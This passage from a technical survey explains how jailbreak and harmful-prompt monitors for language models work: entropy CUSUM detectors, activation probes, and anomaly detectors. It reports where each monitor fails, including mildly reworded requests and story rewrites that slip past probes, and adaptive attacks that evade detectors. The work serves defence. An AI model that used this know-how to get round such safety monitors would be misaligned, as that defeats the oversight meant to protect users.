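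Summing the signal across tokens mattered more than using entropy. When the researchers applied CUSUM to surprisal instead, F1 on LLaMA-2-7B rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Thresholds on single tokens reached only 0.73 with surprisal and 0.70 with entropy. The fluent suffixes evidently left a lasting trace in surprisal too, which averaging over the whole prompt had hidden. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a similar sum over per-token perplexity to find malicious instructions hidden inside documents, but has not yet implemented it.

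According to Bourazas, textbook practice is to set the slack, $k$, to half the rise one wants to detect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that setting $k$ to 0.5 lowered the detector's F1 and put it below the windowed filter's on both Vicuna models. Setting $k$ to −0.5 gave the best results, but it adds half a unit per token even when entropy is normal, so a prompt can score high just by being long. The benchmark matched prompts on perplexity but not length, so part of the improvement may come from attack prompts being longer.

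The detector's false positive rate is far too high for automatic blocking. In a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B with 724 attacks, it caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts, while a windowed filter caught 82% and flagged 37%. When the researchers chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks and reset both thresholds, the detector's false positive rate fell to 18%, while the windowed filter flagged nearly everything. The detector may therefore suit services that receive a lot of technical or multilingual text, as long as a flag leads to a further check rather than a refusal.

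### Screening prompts for a guard model

A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify prompts or answers against a safety policy. Running one on every prompt takes a lot of compute. Meta's Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt in these tests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore tried using their detector to send the guard model only prompts with a high enough CUSUM score, and the system treated all others as harmless.

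The test used a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. The gate saved 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard. Recall fell from 85% to 82%, but precision rose from 77% to 81%, because some harmless prompts that Llama Guard would have wrongly flagged never reached it. With the second version, the gate saved 34% of calls and recall fell from 67% to 65%. Gates based on windowed perplexity saved less than half as many calls.

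All the attacks in that stream had suffixes, so the test could not show whether the gate weakens protection against handwritten jailbreaks. If a jailbreak leaves entropy near the baseline, the gate will let it skip a guard model that might have recognised it. An operator who adopts the gate to save money could therefore end up with less protection against handwritten jailbreaks.

### Reworded requests, new attacks and informed attackers

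The detector works best when a prompt starts as an ordinary request and then changes abruptly. A request reworded from beginning to end may have no such change. The detector could still flag it, because the baseline comes from the system prompt rather than the start of the user's message, but only if the request's entropy stayed unusually high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues limit their claims to suffixes and leave other kinds of attack to future work.

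Many jailbreaks in circulation have no separable suffix. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a defence that deletes the end of a prompt and checks what remains, and the same share of jailbreaks succeeded whether it deleted a tenth of the prompt or half. Measuring uncertainty in the model's answer does not require a change within the prompt. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, 2026) uses only ten newly generated tokens and reports a clear separation between harmless, harmful and adversarial prompts on several models. However, the model has to begin answering before the check can run.

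Even among suffix attacks, the entropy detector's lead over windowed perplexity depends on having seen the attack method. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on each method after setting the threshold using only the others. Across all five methods and six models, its average F1 was 0.47, against 0.48 for windowed perplexity. These scores are lower than the earlier ones partly because each test had at most 312 attacks against 1,012 harmless prompts, so false alarms lower F1 more. The comparison favoured windowed perplexity, since they picked its best window length for each test. But the detector's eight-point lead on LLaMA-2-7B did not extend to unfamiliar attacks. With the slack at −0.5, it regained a lead of two or three points.

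The study did not test any attacks adapted to evade the entropy detector, though some of the gibberish suffixes were adapted to evade Llama Guard. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could try to keep entropy steady, and recommend pairing the detector with a classifier that judges meaning. Having to keep entropy steady as well as perplexity low might make it harder for attackers to find a working prompt, but the perplexity requirement made this harder only until search methods improved.

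### Entropy inside the model

Researchers can also measure entropy at a model's earlier layers using the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used it to track entropy through each prompt at eight layers in each of three models. They compared harmful requests with harmless prompts but did not check whether any of the requests succeeded as jailbreaks.

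Average entropy was unreliable. On one pair of datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.89 depending on the model. Whether entropy rose or fell from token to token was more informative. A score based on how often it moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, measured about two-thirds of the way through the layers, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen3 and 0.76 on Gemma.

Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen3 but to rise on Gemma. These prompts were mostly plain requests without suffixes, so the result doesn't contradict Alshaalan and Rodrigues. But an operator can't assume harmful text always raises entropy, and a detector that adds up only rises would miss a downward trend.

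The signal also failed on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When harmful requests were compared with these lookalikes, the average AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 on Gemma, so the lookalikes usually scored as more suspicious. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that entropy trends reflect how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They suggest combining entropy trends with other signals, including activation probes.

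## How harmfulness probes read activations

Perplexity and entropy measure how predictable a text is, regardless of whether it is harmful. Developers try to detect harm more directly by training a harmfulness probe on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. But the two groups usually differ in more than harmfulness, and the probe may use any of those differences.

### Building a linear probe

The developers run each labelled prompt through the model they want to protect and store the activations at one layer and one token. Each prompt becomes a single vector $h$, often with thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

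$$s = w\cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b.$$

The weights define a direction in activation space, and a prompt scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction. The constant $b$ shifts every score by the same amount. As with a perplexity filter, the developers can use scores on harmless prompts to set a threshold that gives a chosen false positive rate.

Many probes convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 using the logistic function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. The conversion doesn't change how prompts rank by score.

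Developers usually try probes at several layers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a layer halfway through the model. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used the last layer for most tests but found that the best layer varied by dataset. A probe is also specific to the version of the model it was trained on. According to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), alignment training rotated the harm direction in Gemma-3 by 73 degrees.

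### Three ways to fit a probe

The quickest method is difference of means. It averages the harmful activations, averages the harmless ones, and uses the difference as the weights:

$$w = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) note in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that when the threshold is halfway between the two averages, the probe classifies a prompt by which average it is closer to. Their own probe needed only ten labelled pairs.

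Logistic regression instead starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the average of

$$-y\log\sigma(s) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s)),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. This quantity is large when the probe is confident and wrong, so prompts on the wrong side of the boundary have the most influence on the weights.

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only three numbers. The first rises with violent wording, the second with actual harm, and the third with neither. In a real model, single numbers rarely have such clear meanings. The probe's training set has four prompts.

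| Prompt | Label | Activations | Difference-of-means score | Score from the second number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request for weapon instructions | Harmful | (6, 2, 1) | 14 | 2 |
| The same request in mild words | Harmful | (2, 2, 3) | 6 | 2 |
| Question about killing weeds | Harmless | (4, 1, 3) | 9 | 1 |
| Request for a soup recipe | Harmless | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The harmful average is (4, 2, 2) and the harmless average is (2, 1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the probe's weights, (2, 1, 0). The threshold is 7.5, the score of the point halfway between the averages, (3, 1.5, 2). The blunt request scores 2 × 6 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 14, so the probe flags it. The probe misses the mildly worded request, which scores below the threshold, and flags the question about weeds, which scores above it.

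The difference of means gives the first number the most weight because that number's average differs most between the groups. It doesn't account for how much the number varies within each group. Logistic regression would correct the two errors. With further training, the direction of its weights would approach (0, 1, 0), which uses only the second number and separates the groups perfectly at a threshold of 1.5.

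The two methods can also produce nearly the same direction. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) found a cosine of 0.999 between the two methods' directions with 100 examples per class. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which used probes to separate refusals from wrong answers, the cosine was 0.46, close to the 0.45 between the two directions in the example.

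A small neural network passes the activations through one or more intermediate layers before calculating the score. This lets it learn conditions that a weighted sum can't express, such as counting violent words only when the prompt also asks for instructions. The flexibility doesn't always help. On datasets left out of training, Fomin's network had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression.

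### Which tokens to read

Before a chat model processes a message, software adds a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. A probe can read the activations at the last token of the message or at the last added token, just before the model starts to answer.

Mishra and colleagues studied Latent Guard, a published detector that compares a prompt's activations at every layer with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Using prompts that one model refused and another answered, they checked whether each model's Latent Guard score matched its own decision. Their statistic is 0 if the scores are unrelated to the individual model's decision. Across 13 models, it was 0.04 at the end of the message and 0.23 just before the answer. A score taken directly from the model's probability of starting with a refusal reached 0.45.

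Latent Guard also detected more harm at the later position. On the researchers' set of reworded harmful prompts, it caught 44% when it read the later token and 23% when it read the earlier one. The models themselves refused 32%. All three figures are for the same number of false alarms.

A probe at the later position therefore mostly predicts whether the model will refuse. This limits its value against jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak gets the model to answer. The probe did flag 18% of the harmful prompts that the models appeared to answer, but many of those answers may have been harmless. When the researchers checked 135 such answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in unexpected words.

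Developers can also add text to the prompt to give the probe a better position to read from. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the message, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and removed the instruction before the model answered. This raised average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", except at strict thresholds, where naming the real classes helped. The researchers don't claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness itself.

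A probe that reads only the prompt can block a request before the model starts answering, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. Reading the answer as well lets a probe catch harmful help given in response to an innocent-looking request, though some probes cannot do this in time to interrupt the model. All but two of the baseline probes in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) need the complete exchange before they can classify it. If a probe can score each token as it arrives, the service can withhold the token until it has the score.

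Activations change a lot from one token to the next. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering and found that combining scores across the reasoning predicted harmful answers better than using the score from a single token.

### Averages, maximums and long prompts

A probe that scores every token has to combine the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 3 each, ordinary tokens score −1 each, and the threshold is 0. An attacker could hide the request in a long document.

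| Ordinary tokens added | Average score | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 980 | −0.92 | 3 |
| 900,000 | −1.00 | 3 |

A probe's average score across tokens falls as a prompt gets longer because harmful tokens make up a smaller share of the text, just as a short gibberish suffix barely raises the perplexity of a long prompt. The maximum score doesn't fall, but using it causes more false alarms on longer prompts, as a windowed perplexity filter does. If one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold, and such errors are independent, the probe wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless 100-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

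An attention probe tries to avoid dilution by learning which tokens deserve more weight:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}.$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$ after a small neural network has transformed it. The learned vector $q$ determines the token's weight, and $v$ determines its score. The result is still an average, so the 20 harmful tokens have only about 2% of the total weight among 900,000 ordinary tokens, even if each has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

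### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these designs as monitors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, using them to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard for a probe to identify because security professionals ask similar questions for legitimate reasons. The small training set had 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts, 41 attacks spread over several turns, and no long prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code. The attack prompts among them had a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

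The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also chose thresholds on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. Their preferred design calculates an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
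|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly all the long attacks, a clear effect of dilution. The moving average, which gives half its weight to the current token, fixed this but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, cutting its miss rate to 1.3%, but it increased the resources needed for training 22-fold.

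DeepMind's results probably understate how well a linear probe can perform. On public datasets, its linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. The researchers suspect that their training settings suited larger probes.

None of the designs handled every kind of unfamiliar input well. For the story test, another Gemini model rewrote each attack as part of a narrative, and an automatic grader checked that the answers were still harmful. The preferred probe missed 42% of these attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

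The probe's main advantage is that it is more than 10,000 times cheaper than using a language model as the classifier, because it runs on activations that Gemini has already computed. Sending only the 8% of prompts the probe was unsure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic uses a similar cascade. Google has since drawn on this work to put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini.

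### A probe that follows whole conversations

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe built for Reflection AI's model Beam. Beam can use tools such as a command line, so a harmful session may mix attacks with many harmless steps. The researchers wanted to identify both harmful sessions and the harmful steps within them.

A language model divided 52,387 training conversations into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation. An automated judge then answered a set of policy questions about each chunk and labelled it harmful or harmless, or left it unlabelled if the answers conflicted. The training set has about a million labelled chunks from simulated attacks, real deployments and outside suppliers.

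The probe has about 350,000 weights. At each token, it reads one layer's activations and updates a running summary of 128 numbers, so a score can reflect earlier parts of the conversation without processing them again. The highest token score in a chunk becomes the chunk's score. The table compares this probe with two other probes and with Kimi K3, a large language model given a written policy.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting |
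|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with running summary | 65.0% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Neural network on single tokens | 50.3% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Attention probe | 43.4% | 88.4% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 72.7% | 92.6% |

Each setting is the share of harmless conversations that a monitor may flag on validation data. At the 5% setting, all four monitors found nearly the same share of harmful conversations, but the new probe was better at locating the harmful parts. Some of its lead over Kimi K3 may come from the labels, because the same judge labelled the training and test data, and the probe learned from a million of that judge's decisions.

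The first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful conversations and later in 28%. In 10% it came before any chunk the judge had labelled harmful, and in 6% there was no alarm.

Monitoring slowed the model slightly. With 64 users at once, output fell by 0.6% when the probe had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with Beam. Sharing also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

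The researchers tested the probe on other data without changing its thresholds. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. On isolated security questions, it caught 79% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and flagged 2.9%. On real deployments and supplier data, a version trained only on simulated attacks scored 0.70 on AUROC limited to low false positive rates, while a version trained on all three sources scored 0.84.

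They also replayed attacks that an outside red-teaming system had developed against Beam. Of the 15,507 attempts, 1,282 (8.3%) had succeeded. The probe flagged all but 87 of these successes, which would lower the success rate to 0.56%. The attacker could still obtain 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour in the test at least once. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this result is weak evidence of how well the probe would catch attacks designed to evade it.

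### What a probe has learned

Both studies found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on how closely new inputs resemble its training data, and several audits have investigated why.

Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On one dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 69.1%.

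Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A classifier identified the source dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Fomin does not claim that this explains the lower AUROC. Removing 14 suspected shortcuts barely changed the result, because other features took their place.

A more direct check is to compare probes with a baseline that has no access to the model. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined probes that screen an AI agent's conversations for prompt injection. They trained a classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text. Its AUROC on the standard test was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes' scores. In that dataset, attacks arrive at predictable points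 and usually make the text longer.

The researchers then tested the probes on two kinds of harmless text that shared these features. The first was text from the same point in the same conversation, with the malicious instruction removed. The second kept the instruction's formatting but replaced its content with a harmless notice. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the first kind and 98% of the second. Adding such examples to the training data reduced these figures to 17% and 11% in applications that the training data covered.

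*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that harmfulness probes had learned common instruction formats and trigger words. It tested the probes on malicious datasets rewritten to be harmless but with the same phrasing patterns. In one set of tests, accuracy fell from over 99% on the original prompts to between 18% and 37% on the harmless versions. In work by Schwarz (2026) that Mishra and colleagues cite, AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when each harmful prompt had a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

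Another control changes only the information that should decide the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues tested detectors that judge whether a case complies with a written rule. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another did not change detection accuracy, so the detectors must have relied on the description of the case. On unfamiliar datasets, their probe's average AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a classifier using only word frequencies.

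Text classifiers also did well in Mishra and colleagues' tests on reworded prompts. A word-frequency classifier ranked prompts better than the original Latent Guard on all 15 models. Linear and neural-network probes reading the end of the message matched classifiers that used general-purpose text embeddings. Activations had a clear advantage only on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. With 2,000 training examples per class, the linear probe's AUROC on these requests was 0.11 higher than the comparable text classifier's. The probe therefore detected at least some things that this classifier could not learn from the text.

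Even a probe that passes all these controls may not have found the model's own concept of harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* points out that a successful probe shows that some direction separates the prompts, but the model may not use that direction to determine its behavior.

### Harmful prompts without the shortcut

The three-number example shows why shortcuts help attackers. Suppose the training set had only the blunt weapon request, (6, 2, 1), and the soup recipe, (0, 1, 1). Either of the first two numbers would separate them, but the first differs by 6 and the second by only 1. Logistic regression would therefore move towards the weights (6, 1, 0), which weight violent wording six times as heavily as harm.

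With those weights, the blunt request scores 38 and the recipe scores 1, so the threshold halfway between them is 19.5. The probe would pass any test made up of similar prompts. But the mildly worded weapon request, which has the same harm value as the blunt request, scores 14 and gets through. The question about killing weeds scores 25, so the probe wrongly flags it.

Writing the mild request takes no sophisticated disguise or knowledge that a probe exists, and its polite wording is unlikely to raise perplexity. Mishra and colleagues tested 750 harmful requests that came with a justifying argument. On three models they examined closely, between 49% and 76% of these requests got past Latent Guard at both positions and a separate guard model, Llama Guard 3, and received an answer. Some of those answers were probably harmless, since the researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases.

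Adding mild harmful requests and violent-sounding harmless ones to the training data would push the weights towards the second number. Kale and Vishwanath did this with their matched examples, but the improvement did not fully carry over to applications outside the training data. There, their probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text at its default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

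Training against one shortcut can also leave another in place. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on many harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and it became much better at ignoring alarming words. But when they set its threshold using only such prompts, it flagged 59% of harmless questions written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models themselves refused 4% of them.

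## How anomaly detectors differ from probes

A probe trained on some kinds of harmful prompts can miss other kinds. DeepMind's probe, for example, missed cyberattack requests that another model had rewritten as stories. An anomaly detector in its pure form learns only from ordinary activations, so it can catch a new kind of jailbreak. It can also flag a harmless prompt because the detector's developers never collected anything similar.

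### Measuring distance from ordinary activations

Plain distance from the average ordinary activation makes a poor score, because some numbers in an activation vector vary widely between prompts and others hardly vary. A deviation of 3 is routine for a number with a standard deviation of 5 but extraordinary for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

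Here $h$ is the prompt's activation vector, $\mu$ is the average of the ordinary ones, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each number in the vector. The diagonal entries are the variances (the squared standard deviations). Every other entry records how strongly two of the numbers rise and fall together. Multiplying by the inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$, scales the deviation in each direction by the normal spread in that direction. If the numbers vary independently, the formula becomes

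$$d(h) = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(h_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the $i$-th number.

Correlations can change the Mahalanobis distance a lot. Suppose that across ordinary prompts, two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because ordinary prompts almost never push the two numbers in opposite directions.

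The distance $d$ plays roughly the same role for activations as surprisal does for tokens. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a study of linguistic anomalies at different layers, shows that if developers fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to ordinary activations, the negative logarithm of its density at $h$ is $d^2/2$ plus a constant. A large distance therefore means that the activations are improbable under the Gaussian.

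Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer than 4,096 prompts, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Developers can ignore the correlations, blend the estimate with a simpler matrix (shrinkage), or first reduce the activations to a few numbers.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's activations consisted of just two independent numbers that follow bell curves. Ordinary activations have a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A harmfulness probe flags any activation whose first number is above 2. An anomaly detector flags any activation too far from the mean, after dividing each number by its standard deviation. The share of ordinary activations beyond distance $t$ is $e^{-t^2/2}$, so a detector with a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of them.

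| Activation | Probe | Mahalanobis distance | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Flags | 3.0 | Passes, narrowly |
| (0, 3) | Passes | 6.0 | Flags |
| (1, 0.5) | Passes | 1.4 | Passes |

The first two points, (3, 0) and (0, 3), are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but each monitor catches only one of them. The probe catches (3, 0) because a high first number went with harm in its labelled examples. The anomaly detector has no such labels, and it misses this point because the first number varies so much that 3 is only slightly unusual. The probe ignores the second number, so it misses (0, 3), which the anomaly detector catches because it is six standard deviations from the mean. The anomaly detector would also flag (−4, 0), although the probe scores that point as less harmful than almost any ordinary prompt.

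Both monitors allow an activation at (1, 0.5). The region that both allow is an ellipse around the mean that reaches 3.03 in the first number and 1.52 in the second, minus the part where the first number exceeds 2. About 97% of ordinary activations fall inside it. The region has to be large because any monitor that allows ordinary prompts must allow the activations they produce. Tighter thresholds would shrink it but cause more false alarms. We can't tell from the geometry whether a prompt with activations in that region could still get a harmful answer from the model.

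### Why passing one monitor may mean passing the other

In the example, every activation within a distance of 2 from the mean also passes the probe. More generally, at Mahalanobis distance $d$, any linear probe's score is at most $d$ standard deviations above its average on ordinary activations. But an activation can pass the probe and still be far from the mean, because a probe restricts activations in only one direction, so (0, 300) passes as easily as (0, 3). *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports the same asymmetry in language models, where activations close enough to ordinary ones to pass an anomaly detector also pass probes as a side effect.

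This geometric intuition weakens as the number of dimensions grows. Small deviations in thousands of directions add up, so under a Gaussian an ordinary vector of 4,096 numbers lies about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ from the mean. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports typical distances of 50 to 100 in real models, so the detector's threshold has to be higher than that.

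Suppose a jailbreak's activations are ordinary except for a shift of five standard deviations in the probe's direction. The shift adds 25 to the squared distance, which raises the distance from 64 to about 64.2. The anomaly detector would almost certainly miss it, while a probe set for 1% false positives would almost certainly flag it. An activation that passes the anomaly detector will therefore pass the probe only if it is also fairly ordinary in the probe's direction. An activation in the middle of the ordinary ones is likely to be, but a distance below the threshold doesn't guarantee it.

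### Detecting anomalies by reconstruction

A reconstruction-based detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a vector into fewer numbers and rebuilds the original from them. Developers train it only on ordinary activations and score each new activation $h$ by its rebuilding error, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector. They assume the network will rebuild unfamiliar activations badly.

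The assumption can fail. In the two-dimensional example, a linear autoencoder that can keep only one number would keep the first, which varies more, and rebuild every point with 0 as its second number. Its error is 9 for (0, 3) but 0 for both (3, 0) and (300, 0), even though (300, 0) is far from any ordinary point. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) demonstrates this kind of failure theoretically for linear autoencoders and experimentally for non-linear ones on tables and images. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) reports that autoencoders also accurately rebuild some anomalies that lie between separate groups of normal data.

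Several reconstruction-based jailbreak detectors protect models that accept images as well as text. *JailDAM* (2025) had recall between 75% and 100% across four such models and three datasets, with precision of about 98%. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the autoencoder learns only from safe inputs, but its input comes from classifiers trained on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe examples, so labels still influence what the detector can detect.

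*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes other scores, such as the local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the data is around a point and around its neighbours, and a count of the internal features an input activates that were never active on trusted data.

### Anomaly detectors built for jailbreaks

Readable jailbreaks often keep a harmful goal and change only how the prompt presents it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FrameShield, a detector for such prompts. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts so that some pairs shared a goal and others shared a framing, which produced a dataset of 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network to split a model's activations into a goal vector and a framing vector. The split is partial, since each vector still carries some information about the other factor.

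FrameShield examines only the framing vector, which it compares with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It first whitens the vectors, transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and correlations are removed. Plain distance then equals Mahalanobis distance. Next, it discards the directions that accounted for 80% of the original variance and measures the squared length of what remains. In the two-dimensional example, FrameShield's method would ignore the first number, which accounts for 80% of the variance, and would score (0, 3) at 36 and (3, 0) at 0.

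Across eight models, the version of FrameShield that reads the last layer had an accuracy of 58–82%. Using harmful examples to choose the layer raised the range to 74–94%. JBShield, an earlier detector, scored 59–75% on the same prompts. FrameShield's threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but accuracy doesn't show whether it did. On Llama-2-7B, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 58% and an F1 of 0.70, which would mean it flagged roughly 80% of harmless prompts if they made up half the test set. Because the test prompts were fixed, the results don't show how FrameShield would perform against an adaptive attacker.

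In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) also concentrate on directions that normally vary little, because they found the clearest signs of misbehaviour there. Their detector measures how much each layer changes the activations at the prompt's last token. It calculates one distance per layer, ignoring correlations between numbers within the layer, and combines the layers' scores using a second Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage. A deviation spread over several layers can therefore raise an alarm even if no single layer is very unusual. Calibration takes only 200 clean examples.

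Across four models, the detector caught 92% to 100% of template-based role-play jailbreaks, 62% to 100% of milder role-play, and 65.5% to 99% of prompts with machine-made suffixes. It also flagged 27% to 92% of plain harmful requests. The researchers aimed for a 10% false positive rate but measured 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests, which they attribute to the small calibration set. They tested adaptive attackers only on backdoors (hidden behaviours trained into a model) and leave adaptive jailbreaks to future work.

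Two other studies did test adaptive jailbreaks. The detector in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reduces the activations to 15 numbers before calculating a Mahalanobis distance. Each number is the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations at one layer and token. The refusal direction is a difference-of-means direction linked to whether the model refuses. Jailbreaks produced combinations of these numbers that neither harmless prompts nor plain harmful requests produced.

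The new detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against attacks designed to evade JBShield. When attackers knew everything about the new detector, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Derya and Sunar attribute this to conflicting demands on the prompt, which has to suppress the refusal signal to work as a jailbreak but leave that signal looking as it does on harmless prompts.

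*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces distances with ranks. Its detector stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt, closest first. If the three closest references are harmful and the fourth is harmless, the closest harmless reference has rank 4. The detector averages the ranks of the ten closest harmless references, which gives one number per layer.

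A harmless prompt tends to have low ranks across layers. A jailbreak's ranks tend to fluctuate, because its activations lie closer to harmful references at some layers and to harmless ones at others. An isolation forest, fitted only to rank sequences from harmless prompts, then detects unusual sequences. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any sequence it can separate from the rest in only a few splits.

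On Llama-2-7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks with machine-generated suffixes while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. A quarter of the harmless prompts it used as references also contained such words. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, it caught 76% of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B, with false positive rates of 5% and 4%. Four earlier detectors caught at most 28% of the attacks adapted to them.

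Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of the adaptive attempts on Llama-2-7B both evaded the detector and worked as jailbreaks. They multiplied the share that worked, 72%, by the share that the detector missed, 24%, which is correct only if the two outcomes are independent. The true figure is lower if prompts that evade the detector are less likely to work than the rest, and could be as high as 24% if they are more likely to work.

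Both adaptive tests used machine-made suffixes. A perplexity filter would block many of these, so the results don't show how well either detector would work against an adaptive attacker who writes readable prompts.

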